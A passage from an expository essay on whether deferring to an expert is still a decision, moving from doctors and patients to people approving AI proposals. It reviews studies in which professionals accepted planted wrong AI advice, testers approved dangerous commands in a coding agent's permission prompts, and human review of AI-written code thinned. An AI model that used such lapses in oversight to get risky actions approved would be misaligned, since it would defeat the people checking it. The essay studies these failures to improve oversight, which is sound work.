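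Emanuel and Emanuel's *Four Models of the Physician-Patient Relationship* shows why the same advice can help one patient and override another. Each model assumes something different about the patient's values.

| Model | Assumption about the patient's values | The doctor's task |
|---|---|---|
| Paternalistic | Doctor and patient share the same objective values | Promote the patient's good, whatever she currently prefers |
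| Informative | The patient knows her values, and they are fixed | Supply the facts and carry out her choice |
| Interpretive | Her values are unclear or in conflict | Help her to work out what she wants |
| Deliberative | Her values can develop through discussion | Discuss which health-related values are worth pursuing |

Quill and Brody's argument works best for patients whose values are still unclear or open to discussion. A patient who knows exactly what she wants needs facts more than guidance, although a doctor could still tell her which treatment best fits her wishes.

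Quill and Brody's proposal also depends on the patient arguing back, and few of the Americans over 40 in the earlier survey said they would. If the doctor gives his opinion and the patient keeps hers to herself, the exchange that was supposed to enhance her autonomy doesn't happen. The one-sentence advice in the experiment with German psychiatric inpatients is very different from the exchange they proposed, but it may be close to what many patients get from a hurried doctor.

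### Value judgements in medical dress

The bioethicist Robert Veatch doubted that doctors could know what to recommend in the first place. A doctor's training tells him what a treatment is likely to do. It doesn't tell him whether the result is worth having. The advice to have surgery for an early prostate cancer needs at least three premises:

- Surgery lowers the man's risk of dying of the cancer by a certain amount.
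- Surgery carries a certain risk of leaving him impotent or incontinent.
- For this man, the lower risk of death is worth the higher risk of those complications.

The first two are medical and the last is a value judgement, but the patient hears all three from his doctor in one sentence and may take them all as medicine. If he defers, he accepts the doctor's values without realising it. In *Abandoning Informed Consent* (1995), Veatch concluded that asking a patient to consent to whatever the doctor thinks best is not enough, because even a conscientious doctor can't work out what is best for someone else's life as a whole. He suggested that patients look for doctors who share their deepest values, so that the judgements hidden in the advice would at least resemble their own.

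The disagreements between urologists and radiation oncologists support him, as does the finding by Scherr and colleagues that recommendations did not follow the men's preferences.

However, the doctor can ask the man how much he would mind impotence and then say, "Since that matters so much to you, I would wait." The patient has then supplied the value judgement, and the doctor has only drawn the conclusion. Some value judgements are so widely shared that leaving them unstated does little harm, as in the choice between the two operations for colon cancer. Veatch's objection is strongest for preference-sensitive decisions in which the doctor hasn't asked what the patient values. Finding a doctor with similar values is at best a partial remedy, since two people with the same religion or politics may feel differently about a colostomy.

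### Deference as a failure of communication

Ubel and colleagues think many doctors try to involve their patients but fail. They had watched doctors try earnestly and still explain the important facts unclearly, overwhelm patients with irrelevant ones, overlook emotions that made it hard to choose, and recommend a treatment before discussing the patient's goals.

Their argument weakens Schneider's case, because a patient who leaves the decision to the doctor after a bewildering explanation may do so only because she has no usable alternative. If so, her deference results from how the consultation went and is weak evidence of her attitude to autonomy.

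Ubel and Schneider would probably disagree about what patients would do if doctors first explained the options clearly and asked about their goals. Schneider would be right about any patients who still left the decision to the doctor. In the German screening experiment, fuller information made people less ready to give up their first choice on a doctor's advice, but some still did, which suggests that Ubel and Schneider may each be right about some people.

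*Autonomy, information and paternalism in clinical communication* (2017), a response to Ubel and colleagues, accepts their description of what goes wrong but questions what follows from it. It argues that a weak form of paternalism is defensible and consistent with the remedies they propose. Weak paternalism usually means stepping in for people whose choice isn't sufficiently informed or voluntary. For example, a doctor might see that his patient is too shocked to take anything in and leave out half the statistics until she has calmed down. He is deciding for her what she should hear. She may be better able to choose as a result, but the danger is that the same doctor judges when she is ready.

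Patients also contribute to the failure. According to an expert interviewed by Urology Times (2025), they spend very little of the consultation stating their values and preferences. This does little to excuse doctors, since few people would tell a urologist how much they care about sex without being asked.

### When deference is still a decision

These arguments suggest that a person who follows an expert still makes the decision if three conditions are met. She must know that she has a choice. She must be able to refuse the advice without facing consequences she could not bear. The advice must also be based on her own aims, so that it would have been different if she had wanted something else.

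A patient can delegate a decision only if she knows there is one to make. Only 45.9% of the Japanese myeloma patients said that a doctor had presented treatment options when treatment began. Some of the rest may have forgotten, but those who heard of only one treatment can't have chosen to let the doctor decide between several. A patient doesn't need to understand every option, and she can decide not to hear the details, as long as she knows that the options exist and that other people might choose differently.

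For a decision to be one's own, the consequences of refusing the advice have to be bearable, but only some consequences count. A man who declines surgery may die of his cancer. That makes his choice hard, but it is still his, because the danger comes from the disease. It is different if he agrees because he fears that the urologist will be offended and give him worse care, since the adviser then controls the penalty for ignoring the advice. Danial Williams, who pleaded guilty to avoid the death penalty, is a harder case. His lawyers did not create that threat, and their advice may have been sound, but a choice made under threat of execution was hardly free.

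When advice meets the condition of serving the person's aims, she has much less need for independent judgement. A patient can avoid a bad treatment because she would have rejected it or because her doctor, knowing what she wants, would never have proposed it. In the economic model, the doctor in the second case has a high α. His patient may approve everything he recommends and still get what she would have chosen with full knowledge. But she has to trust that he is serving her aims, so the other two conditions still matter. If a doctor happens to guess a patient's wishes correctly and treats her without mentioning the alternatives, she hasn't made the decision, even though the treatment is what she wanted.

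Aims matter less when the question is mostly technical, such as which antibiotic to use. People can also delegate part of a decision. A patient might tell her surgeon that she wants to avoid a colostomy if at all possible, and leave the choice of operation to him.

The men at the veterans' hospitals had read a decision aid, so they knew they had a choice. They could probably have refused their urologists' advice without unbearable consequences, since some did. But the urologists seldom asked how important sex was to them, and recommended active treatment to most of those who had initially preferred surveillance. The urologists may have been right about many of these tumours, but for most of the men, nobody had learned enough about their aims to base the advice on them.

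## What gives the lay party's own judgement more weight?

The men at the veterans' hospitals had all read a decision aid before they saw the urologist, and most still followed the urologist's recommendation. So information alone may not be enough to give patients control. Doctors and researchers have also tried prompting patients to ask questions, training doctors to find out what patients value, offering second opinions, and wording options so that people have to choose instead of accepting a default.

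### Decision aids

A decision aid should give a patient an informed view of her own against which to check the doctor's recommendation.

*Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (Stacey, Lewis and colleagues, 2024) combined 209 randomised trials involving 107,698 participants. It is the latest review of the subject from Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence. People who received an aid scored 11.9 points higher out of 100 on knowledge tests than people who had usual care. They were also almost twice as likely to judge the risks accurately, and they felt clearer about their values.

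Patients who used decision aids were also 28% less likely to leave the decision to the clinician. In the survey of cancer outpatients, 28% said the doctor had decided alone, and a reduction of this size would lower that to about 20%. The aids had no detectable effect on how much people regretted their decision. They lengthened the visit by a minute and a half when the clinician used them during it, but had no clear effect on its length when the patient used them beforehand.

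The result that bears most directly on control is that people with a decision aid were 75% more likely to make an informed choice that fitted their values. Cochrane's *Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions* reports only moderate confidence in this estimate because just 21 of the 209 trials contributed to it.

### Measuring the match between values and choice

In one common method, researchers quiz patients about the treatment or test, ask about their attitude to it, and record what they choose. They count a patient's choice as informed and matching if she passes the quiz and the choice agrees with her attitude.

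This score can rise because patients know more, even if nobody chooses differently. Suppose that 40 of 100 patients pass the quiz in ordinary care, and 70 of 100 pass after reading an aid. In both groups, 80% of those who pass also choose in line with their attitude. The share of patients who do both then rises from 32% to 56%, or by a factor of 1.75, which is the size of the effect in the Cochrane review.

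The timing of the questions matters too. If researchers ask about attitudes after the consultation, a patient who adopted her doctor's view, as some people in the knee experiment seem to have done, will appear to have acted on her own values.

Other researchers calculate which treatment people with particular values usually have, and count a patient's treatment as matching her values if it is that one. This method fails when doctors effectively decide. If 80 of 100 patients have surgery on their doctors' advice, whatever their values, the calculation will predict surgery for everyone, and 80% of the patients will count as having a treatment that matches their values.

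A better measure would record what patients value before the doctor gives any advice, and score the match separately from knowledge.

### Do decision aids change what people choose?

Decision aids help patients know more and feel less conflict about the decision, but on average they hardly change how many choose surgery. *Patient decision support interventions for candidates considering elective surgeries* (Cheng, Bansback and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 58 trials with 14,981 adults and found this pattern.

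The table gives the overall result and some results for particular operations. A ratio below 1 means fewer people chose the invasive option with an aid than without one.

| Decision | Trials | Ratio | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery on the lower back | 2 | 0.70 | 0.49 to 1.01 |
| Permanent mechanical heart pump | 2 | 0.77 | 0.51 to 1.15 |
| Surgery for prostate cancer | 3 | 0.91 | 0.65 to 1.26 |
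| Joint replacement | 6 | 1.01 | 0.89 to 1.15 |
| Preventive removal of the breasts, ovaries or womb | 5 | 1.12 | 1.01 to 1.24 |
| All operations | 42 | 0.97 | 0.90 to 1.04 |

Decision aids may discourage some operations and encourage others, although the differences between operations could be due to chance (p = .08). When a trial did not report which treatment patients had, the reviewers used the treatment patients said they preferred. An aid could change that preference without changing the treatment patients had.

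Earlier evidence seemed to give more support to the idea that informed patients avoid surgery. The 2014 edition of the Cochrane review found that fewer people chose major elective surgery after using a decision aid.

In screening trials, decision aids also improved knowledge without changing behaviour. *Improving Breast Cancer Outcomes by Enhanced Activities in Early Detection and Diagnosis* (2026) pooled earlier reviews and found that aids more than tripled the odds of good knowledge about breast cancer risk and screening, but had no clear effect on how many women had the test. AusDoc's *Prostate cancer decision aids 'make no difference'* describes a review of 19 trials with more than 12,700 men, in which aids did not affect whether men had a blood test for prostate cancer. The aids were often poor, and only four of the 12 gave the probability of a true-negative result.

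The aids could have influenced patients' choices even if the total number of operations didn't change. If 15 of 100 patients gave up an operation they didn't want and another 15 chose one they had feared, the total would stay the same, but 30 people might have a treatment that suited them better. The trials would show this only if they compared each patient's choice with a good record of her values, which few did.

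### Informed patients who still follow the recommendation

A patient can understand every option and still do what the doctor says. Suppose that an aid leads 20 of 100 patients to prefer surveillance instead of surgery. They then see doctors whose recommendations haven't changed. If 80% of the patients ratify whatever they hear, and those whose preferences changed are typical, the aid prevents only four operations:

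Change in treatment = change in preference × share who decide for themselves = 20 × 0.2 = 4

If 50 of the 100 would otherwise have had surgery, 46 now have it, a ratio of 0.92. That is within the margin of error for all operations in the table, so the trials can't rule out such an effect. A single trial would need roughly 2,400 patients in each group to detect it reliably, and the largest trial in the review by Cheng and colleagues had 1,485 in total.

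This may have happened to the men with prostate cancer who received different aids and wanted different treatments before the visit, but then had much the same treatments. *Patient and provider experiences with active surveillance*, a review of 73 studies mostly about prostate cancer, likewise found that the doctor's recommendation was the most influential factor in whether patients began surveillance.

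Information gives patients some protection, as the German screening experiment showed. But a decision aid that doesn't change the recommendation can protect only patients who are willing to go against it. The others will get a treatment that suits them only if the recommendation changes or they hear a different one.

### Three questions for the doctor

Patients can change what the doctor says by asking questions. In *Three questions that patients can ask to improve the quality of information*, Shepherd and colleagues (2011) tested "What are my options?", "What are the benefits and harms?" and "How likely are these?"

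Two actors pretending to have mild to moderate depression made unannounced visits to 18 family doctors in Sydney. Only one of them asked the three questions. Each doctor saw both actors, in random order. The doctors gave more information about treatments when the actor asked the questions, and their average OPTION score was 36 instead of 25. Some of the difference could come from the actors, because the same one always asked the questions.

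That gain is about as large as the gain from training GPs or giving them decision aids, and the patient has to say only three sentences. But the actors had no depression to treat and no decision to make, so the trial can't show whether the questions would change patients' choices.

Real patients seem able to ask the three questions. In *Can consumers learn to ask three questions to improve shared decision making*, 121 people at a reproductive and sexual health clinic watched a four-minute video about the questions in the waiting room. Afterwards, 69% said they had asked at least one, and 29% said they had asked all three. Among those who had a decision to make, the figures were 87% and 43%. The study had no comparison group, and many patients would ask about their options without a video.

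Longer lists of questions for cancer patients have had mixed results. *Psychosocial Care for Adult Cancer Patients*, a guideline from the Italian Medical Oncology Association, reports that patients with a list asked more questions in four of six trials. Patients remembered more in two of four trials, and in both the doctor had endorsed the list. This fits the idea that patients hold back for fear of seeming difficult, since they have less reason to worry when the doctor has invited their questions.

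A doctor can answer all three questions without justifying a recommendation. To test the recommendation, a patient could also ask, "What would have to matter to me for you to recommend something else?" A doctor who can't answer probably hasn't considered the patient's values.

### Asking about values before recommending

The most direct way to give a patient's values more weight is for the doctor to learn them before making a recommendation, and to base the recommendation on them. Elwyn and colleagues built their three-talk model of the consultation around this idea. In the 2017 version, the doctor begins with "team talk", explaining that there is a choice, offering support and asking about the patient's goals. In "option talk", the doctor and patient compare the alternatives and their risks. In "decision talk", they use the patient's informed preferences to reach a decision.

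The order matters because a doctor who has already said "I'd go for surgery" will find it harder to learn what the patient thought beforehand. But choosing first isn't enough. The German inpatients chose a drug first, and this gave them little protection because the advice they then heard took no account of their choice.

Training can get doctors to ask more and explain more, as the gains in OPTION scores suggest. Those scores don't reveal whether the answers altered the advice. A simple figure would help:

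Responsiveness = P(doctor recommends A | patient prefers A) − P(doctor recommends A | patient prefers B)

At the veterans' hospitals, responsiveness for active treatment was about −8 points (60% minus 68%). Researchers could give randomly chosen urologists a short statement of each patient's values before the visit and see whether the figure rises. It shouldn't reach 100, because treatment should also depend on the disease.

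Changing how doctors advise patients can change treatment. For *A Systematic Approach to Discussing Active Surveillance with Patients*, Ehdaie, Assel and colleagues (2017) taught five surgeons to present surveillance more persuasively to men with low-risk prostate cancer. The one-hour session covered ways of framing the options and drew on negotiation research. The share of men choosing surveillance rose from 69% of 761 before the session to 81% of 242 afterwards.

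Surveillance was becoming more common anyway. After adjusting for this trend and for differences between the patients, the researchers estimated a gain of 9.1 percentage points, with a margin of error from a loss of 0.4 to a gain of 19.4. The result is suggestive, but comparing two periods gives weaker evidence than a randomised trial.

Ehdaie and colleagues meant the training to increase acceptance of surveillance, not to find out what patients valued. They regarded much of the surgery and radiation as unnecessary, and they may be right about most of these men, 80% of whom had very low-risk disease. But a man who can't bear to live with an untreated cancer needs a surgeon who will notice that, and better framing could instead make his objection easier to overcome. The study is evidence that the doctor's advice matters, but not that the patient's judgement gained weight.

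### Second opinions

A patient who hears two conflicting recommendations can't simply do what the doctor says. Second opinions often produce such conflicts. *Outcomes of second opinions in general internal medicine* cites studies from several specialties in which second opinions changed treatment for 20% to 60% of patients. *Patient-driven second opinions in oncology* (Jahanzeb, 2026) reports changes in diagnosis, treatment or prognosis in 12% to 69% of cancer cases.

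The ranges are wide partly because researchers count different things as a change. *Patient-initiated second medical consultations* (Greenfield, Shmueli and colleagues, 2021) reports a group of surgical cancer cases in which the two opinions were identical in 68%, differed slightly in 16% and differed seriously in 16%. The figures also come from people who sought a second opinion, some of whom already doubted the first.

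Some changes correct a medical mistake. In a German study of women with breast and gynaecological cancers, 34.8% of first consultations did not comply with treatment guidelines. A better plan greatly benefits the patient, but it doesn't require more judgement from her.

When two doctors disagree, many patients may just follow the second one. Greenfield and colleagues cite a survey in which apparently 68% of patients said they would change their treatment, at least partly, if the second opinion differed from the first. In an Israeli survey, 91% of people who had sought a second opinion preferred it to the first. They had often chosen the second doctor themselves, and they heard that doctor's advice last.

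Always following the second doctor gains little, as a hypothetical case shows. Two doctors each recommend the better of two treatments for a particular patient 80% of the time, and their errors are independent.

| What the doctors recommend | Probability |
|---|---|
| Both recommend the better treatment | 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% |
| They disagree | 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% |
| Both recommend the worse treatment | 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% |

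A patient who always follows the second doctor gets the better treatment 80% of the time, the same as if she had seen only one. If she can use her own values to pick the right side in three-quarters of the disagreements, she gets it 88% of the time (64% from cases where both doctors recommend it, plus 24% from cases where they disagree).

Real second opinions are less independent than this. In interviews with 26 Dutch cancer and blood specialists, those giving second opinions said they avoided reporting minor disagreements, to protect their relationship with the first doctor. Jahanzeb also cites an American survey of 238 men with prostate cancer. Urologists recommended surgery to 71% at the first opinion and 91% at the second, when they also mentioned fewer options. Perhaps men who wanted surgery went looking for another surgeon. Either way, a second urologist was a poor source of alternatives,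 but consulting a radiation oncologist seems to change men's choices considerably.

Second opinions also do not reach many of the patients who defer most. Between 6.5% and 42% of cancer patients seek one, depending on the study, and they tend to be younger, better educated and better off. Between 49% and 81% of patients gave confirmation or reassurance as a reason for seeking one.

Hospitals can instead have several specialists discuss the case together, which reaches patients who would never ask for another opinion. In *Patient and Context Factors in the Adoption of Active Surveillance*, men whose care included such a discussion were more likely to choose surveillance, though hospitals that hold these discussions may favour surveillance anyway. The discussion may also hide useful disagreement from patients if the specialists settle their differences privately and present a single plan.

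### Time and active choice

Time away from the adviser can help a patient who agreed mainly to avoid an awkward refusal, as it helped some people in the lottery experiment. Patients also need information early enough to use it. *Impact of a Decision Aid on Perceptions of Shared Decision‐Making* cites a trial in which a decision aid for people already waiting for possible shoulder surgery changed neither their intentions nor how many made an informed choice. The paper attributes this mainly to the timing and to how people received the aid.

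The evidence for removing a default is stronger. Montoy, Dow and Kaplan (2016), in *Patient choice in opt-in, active choice, and opt-out HIV screening*, randomly varied how staff offered an HIV test to 4,800 patients in an emergency department. *Cash incentives versus defaults for HIV testing*, a similar trial, gives the wording of such offers. Under opt-in, staff told patients that they could let someone know if they wanted a test. Under active choice, staff asked, "Would you like a test today?" Under opt-out, they said, "You will be tested unless you decline."

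| Type of offer | Accepted the test |
|---|---|
| Opt-in | 38.0% |
| Active choice | 51.3% |
| Opt-out | 65.9% |

Compared with active choice, opt-in lowered acceptance of the test by 13 percentage points and opt-out raised it by 15. Montoy and colleagues suggest that active choice may come closest to what patients really want, which is plausible because patients neither have to ask for a test nor have to refuse one. The opt-out effect was smaller among people who reported high-risk behaviour, possibly because they had firmer views about being tested. The trial took place in a single hospital, and patients agreed to join the study only after hearing the offer, which could have affected the comparison slightly.

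If people read a default as advice, active choice removes an unspoken recommendation, and this trial is good evidence that removing it changes decisions. But active choice doesn't stop a doctor from giving her recommendation aloud. If she asks "Would you like a test today?" and adds "I would", the patient again has to decide whether to disagree with her.

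## Does a person's approval of an AI system's proposal carry independent judgement?

In many workplaces, AI systems now make proposals that a person must approve. A program suggests a diagnosis, and a doctor accepts or changes it. Software scores a loan application, and a bank employee signs the refusal. A coding agent, an AI system that writes software and runs commands, asks its user for permission to delete files. The approver has formal authority in each case, as a patient does over an operation. But the approver is often a professional, so a doctor whose patients usually follow her recommendations may now be following those of an AI system.

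Independent judgement here means being ready to reject a bad proposal. Researchers can test this more directly in someone approving an AI system's proposals than in a patient, because they can write a case with a known answer and attach wrong advice to it without harming anyone. Many of these experiments test for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

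### Doctors with wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025, in which 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases. All of them had completed 20 hours of training in using AI and evaluating its output. They could choose whether to look at ChatGPT's recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others.

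The average understates the effect of a wrong recommendation, because both groups had sound advice on the other three cases. If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, scores on those cases were about 23 points lower. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the doctors with flawed advice did worse than they would have alone.

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) compared clinicians' treatment decisions for acute respiratory failure with and without an AI system's predictions. When the system showed them inaccurate predictions, they chose the right treatment 50% of the time, significantly less often than when they worked alone. Withholding the inaccurate predictions reduced the harm overall but made clinicians more likely to undertreat patients who needed help. Some may have taken the missing prediction as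 a sign that nothing was wrong, much as people take a default option as advice.

Experience gives some protection. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
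|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the suggestion was wrong. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors also resisted bad suggestions somewhat better than laypeople. When the AI gave a wrong label without an explanation, 66% of the tutors' answers were wrong, compared with 75.5% for laypeople recruited online.

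People can also keep their own view of the facts and still act on an AI system's estimate. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* gave radiology trainees wrong estimates of breast cancer risk. In 19.4% of the cases where trainees had put the mammogram in the right category, they changed their plan for the patient to fit the wrong estimate. A wrong category with the right plan occurred in only 4.3%. A test that scored only how trainees read the image would not have detected these changes in their plans.

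### Does it help to judge first?

One safeguard is to make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, did this with 46 dermatology doctors, who answered 16 questions each. After recording an answer, each doctor saw an AI system's answer and its cited sources, rated whether each source supported that answer, and could then change their own. The system made some errors, none of them planted by the researchers.

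The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they saw the AI's answers. They switched to the right answer in 64.3% of the 171 cases where they were wrong and the AI was right, but gave up the right answer in 35.4% of the 48 cases where they were right and the AI was wrong. So bad advice often swayed doctors who had already answered, as it did the German inpatients who named a drug before hearing that their doctor preferred the other. Answering first may still have helped, but the study can't show this because no doctor saw the AI's answer first.

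Doctors abandoned their own right answer for the AI's wrong one in 15 of 23 cases when they thought at least one cited source supported the AI's answer, and in 2 of 25 cases when they did not. The sources may not explain the whole difference, because the researchers did not assign them at random, and doctors already convinced by the answer may have been quicker to see support for it.

In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) had 70 American doctors work through difficult cases with a version of GPT-4. Some saw the AI's analysis before answering, and others wrote their own answers first. Those who answered first scored 75% on average before seeing the analysis and 82% after. Those who saw the analysis first scored 85%, but the 3-point difference between the groups' final scores could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the doctors who saw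 the analysis first scored 8.9 points higher.

This is weak evidence against judging first. The AI scored 87% or 90% on its own (the paper gives both figures), so anything that moved doctors towards its answers would have raised their scores. The trial would have needed to include bad advice to compare how well each approach protects against it. It did find an unexpected problem with having the doctor judge first. The researchers had told the AI to analyse each case independently, but its analysis seemed to borrow from the answers the doctor had pasted in, so a doctor could mistake a repetition of her own view for a second opinion.

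### Accepting bad advice and rejecting good advice

A person who agrees with a wrong AI has not necessarily deferred to it, because they might have been wrong without it. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which eight pathologists reviewed the same cases with and without AI, four weeks apart. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and the pathologist using it made the same error in 93 of those 120. In 81 of the 93, the pathologist had also been wrong without the AI, and in the other 12 the pathologist had been right without it.

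Twelve in 5,264 is a tiny share, mainly because this AI was seldom wrong. A better measure of deference counts only the cases in which the AI was wrong and the pathologist had been right unaided. There were at most 39 of these (120 minus 81), so the pathologists deferred to the AI in at least 31% of them, close to the 35.4% among the dermatology doctors.

People also make mistakes by rejecting correct AI advice. Endoscopists looking for early cancer in the gullet disregarded correct AI suggestions and reached a wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases, according to *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the American public followed incorrect advice in 9% of trials and cadets at the West Point military academy did so in 3.9%, but both groups rejected correct advice more often. This study's percentages seem to be shares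 of all trials, so they depend partly on how often the advice was wrong.

Someone who distrusts every proposal will avoid automation bias completely. In an art task in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026), the people who did best when the AI misled them tended to do worse when it was right (a correlation of −0.42). A measure of independent judgement therefore has to count both kinds of answer:

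Discrimination = P(accepts | good proposal) − P(accepts | bad proposal)

Someone who approves everything, rejects everything or tosses a coin scores 0, and a perfect judge scores 100 points. The table applies this score to two studies that recorded people's answers before and after the advice. Taking up good advice means replacing a wrong answer with the AI's right one, and taking up bad advice means giving up a right answer when the AI was wrong.

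| Study and task | Took up good advice | Took up bad advice | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chanda and colleagues, all cases | 64% | 35% | 29 points |
| Same, a source seemed to support the AI | 77% | 65% | 12 points |
| Same, no source seemed to support the AI | 34% | 8% | 26 points |
| *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, art | 31% | 33% | −3 points |
| *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, dermatology | 10% | 15% | −5 points |

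The professionals in the last row kept 85% of their right answers despite misleading advice, but they kept their wrong answers even more often, so their apparent independence was stubbornness rather than discernment. The figures are rough. People who start with the right answer probably have better reasons for it than people who start with a wrong one, which should raise the score. Researchers' choice of plausible misleading advice would lower it.

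Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had about 1,400 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring and lending decisions with recommendations from either a fair AI or a biased one. The professionals followed the advice in 55% of cases whichever system it came from, so they did not compensate for the bias by following the biased system less often. A biased system still makes many reasonable recommendations, so the equal rates don't prove that the professionals accepted every discriminatory one. According to EU Policy Lab (2025), the fair AI reduced gender bias in the decisions but did not eliminate it.

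### Permission prompts

Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, used to ask its user by default before it ran a command. Users approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). As with patients and doctors, the approval rate alone is weak evidence of independent judgement, because most of the commands are probably safe.

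Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

If the testers had approved safe commands as often as ordinary users approve all prompts, their discrimination would be about 11 points (97% minus 86.4%), falling to about two after 50 prompts. These figures are guesses, because Anthropic doesn't report how the testers responded to safe commands. The testers also had less to lose than real users because they were not working on their own projects, but they knew that someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful.

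Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result. It used the study to support replacing most prompts with "auto mode", in which a second AI system screens commands and blocks the risky ones. That system blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. But a system that blocked every command would score 100%, and Anthropic does not report how many safe commands auto mode blocked in the study.

Users treat plans very differently from commands, rejecting 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. A plan is in ordinary language and concerns what the user wants done, which the user knows better than anyone, while a command is a technical means to that end. American lawyers and clients divide their decisions in much the same way, with the client choosing the objectives. The rejections show that users exercise their veto over plans, though some rejections may only be requests for more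 detail.

Supervision also changes with experience. According to The Decoder's report on a study Anthropic published in February 2026, new users let the agent work without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Over the same range, the share of work steps that users interrupted rose from about 5% to 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to intervening when something goes wrong.

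The figures don't show whether experienced users interrupt at the right moments. People who have used the agent 750 times may also have trusted it more from the start. Anthropic concedes in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (reposted by The Greek Courier, 2026) that some users may simply be changing a default they never liked.

Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on most of Anthropic's individual and team plans have started in auto mode unless the user had chosen otherwise. Users in auto mode no longer approve most commands. They keep the formal right to switch back, but defaults strongly influence choices in medicine and probably will here too.

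### Human review of AI-written code

Programmers usually submit changes to shared software as pull requests, which colleagues can review before merging them into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of a software company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that AI should double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, AI had written about 90% of them.

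| Measure | Before | At the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 (2.09 times as many) |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Received a written comment from a reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI system | About 19% | About 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. If the percentages apply to those totals, about nine times as many pull requests as before received no human review. The number that received a written comment also rose, by about two-thirds, so reviewers were doing more careful work in total, but it was spread over far more code.

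The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. The code may have improved, the AI reviewers may have caught what people used to catch, or defects may have gone unnoticed because fewer people were reading the code, so the fall does not show that the missing human reviews had never mattered. He and colleagues warn that reverts and merge rates miss incidents and code that is hard to maintain. They take the figures as evidence only against a sudden drop in quality.

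The merge rate is even harder to interpret. The share of pull requests that went unmerged rose from 9% to 15%, which could mean that reviewers rejected more or that developers abandoned more attempts. The company also chose the merge rate as its measure of success, and the rate rises when reviewers approve pull requests without reading them.

Reviewers examined AI-written code before accepting it. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, those written by AI drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to merge after the first review. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) also found that pull requests from four of five coding agents drew more comments than human ones, though they merged faster on average.

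Reviewers may be paying less attention to all code, whether or not AI helped write it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) tracked between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter from early 2024. Human comments per line of code fell for both AI-assisted and other pull requests. People reviewed AI-assisted pull requests less often, typically by 8.1 percentage points, but that gap disappeared after the analysis adjusted for how much each contributor submitted.

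### What European law requires

European law already recognises that a machine can in effect make a decision that a person formally makes. The EU's data protection regulation forbids organisations from making decisions solely by automated means if they have legal or similarly serious effects on someone, with exceptions such as when that person explicitly consents.

In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), a German lender refused someone a loan after SCHUFA, a credit agency, gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only produced scores and that the lender made the decision. The European Court of Justice held that the score can itself be the automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A poor score led to refusal almost every time. If the rule on automated decisions covered only the lender's final step, the applicant could have lost her protection, because the agency would say it had made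 no decision and the lender could not explain the score.

In effect, the court considered who held real authority and found that it could be the agency. The court didn't specify how much reliance on the score is too much, and a high rate of agreement with the score isn't enough by itself to determine that.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that supply "high-risk" systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of what the article calls "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. For most uses of systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

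These duties were due to begin in August 2026. An amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date applies to hiring and credit scoring, and the later one to AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

Awareness of automation bias is probably a weak safeguard, because planted errors lowered the scores of the doctors in Pakistan despite their training. Article 14 would be more demanding if it required companies to show how many bad proposals their overseers reject.

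### What carries over from medicine

Unequal knowledge is the clearest parallel between expert recommendations and AI proposals. A user who can't understand a command is in much the same position as a patient who can't assess an operation, and it can be rational for both to approve, as in Aghion and Tirole's model. Deferring can be rational even for an expert. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI did considerably better than the unaided doctors, so a doctor who always deferred to it would have done better too.

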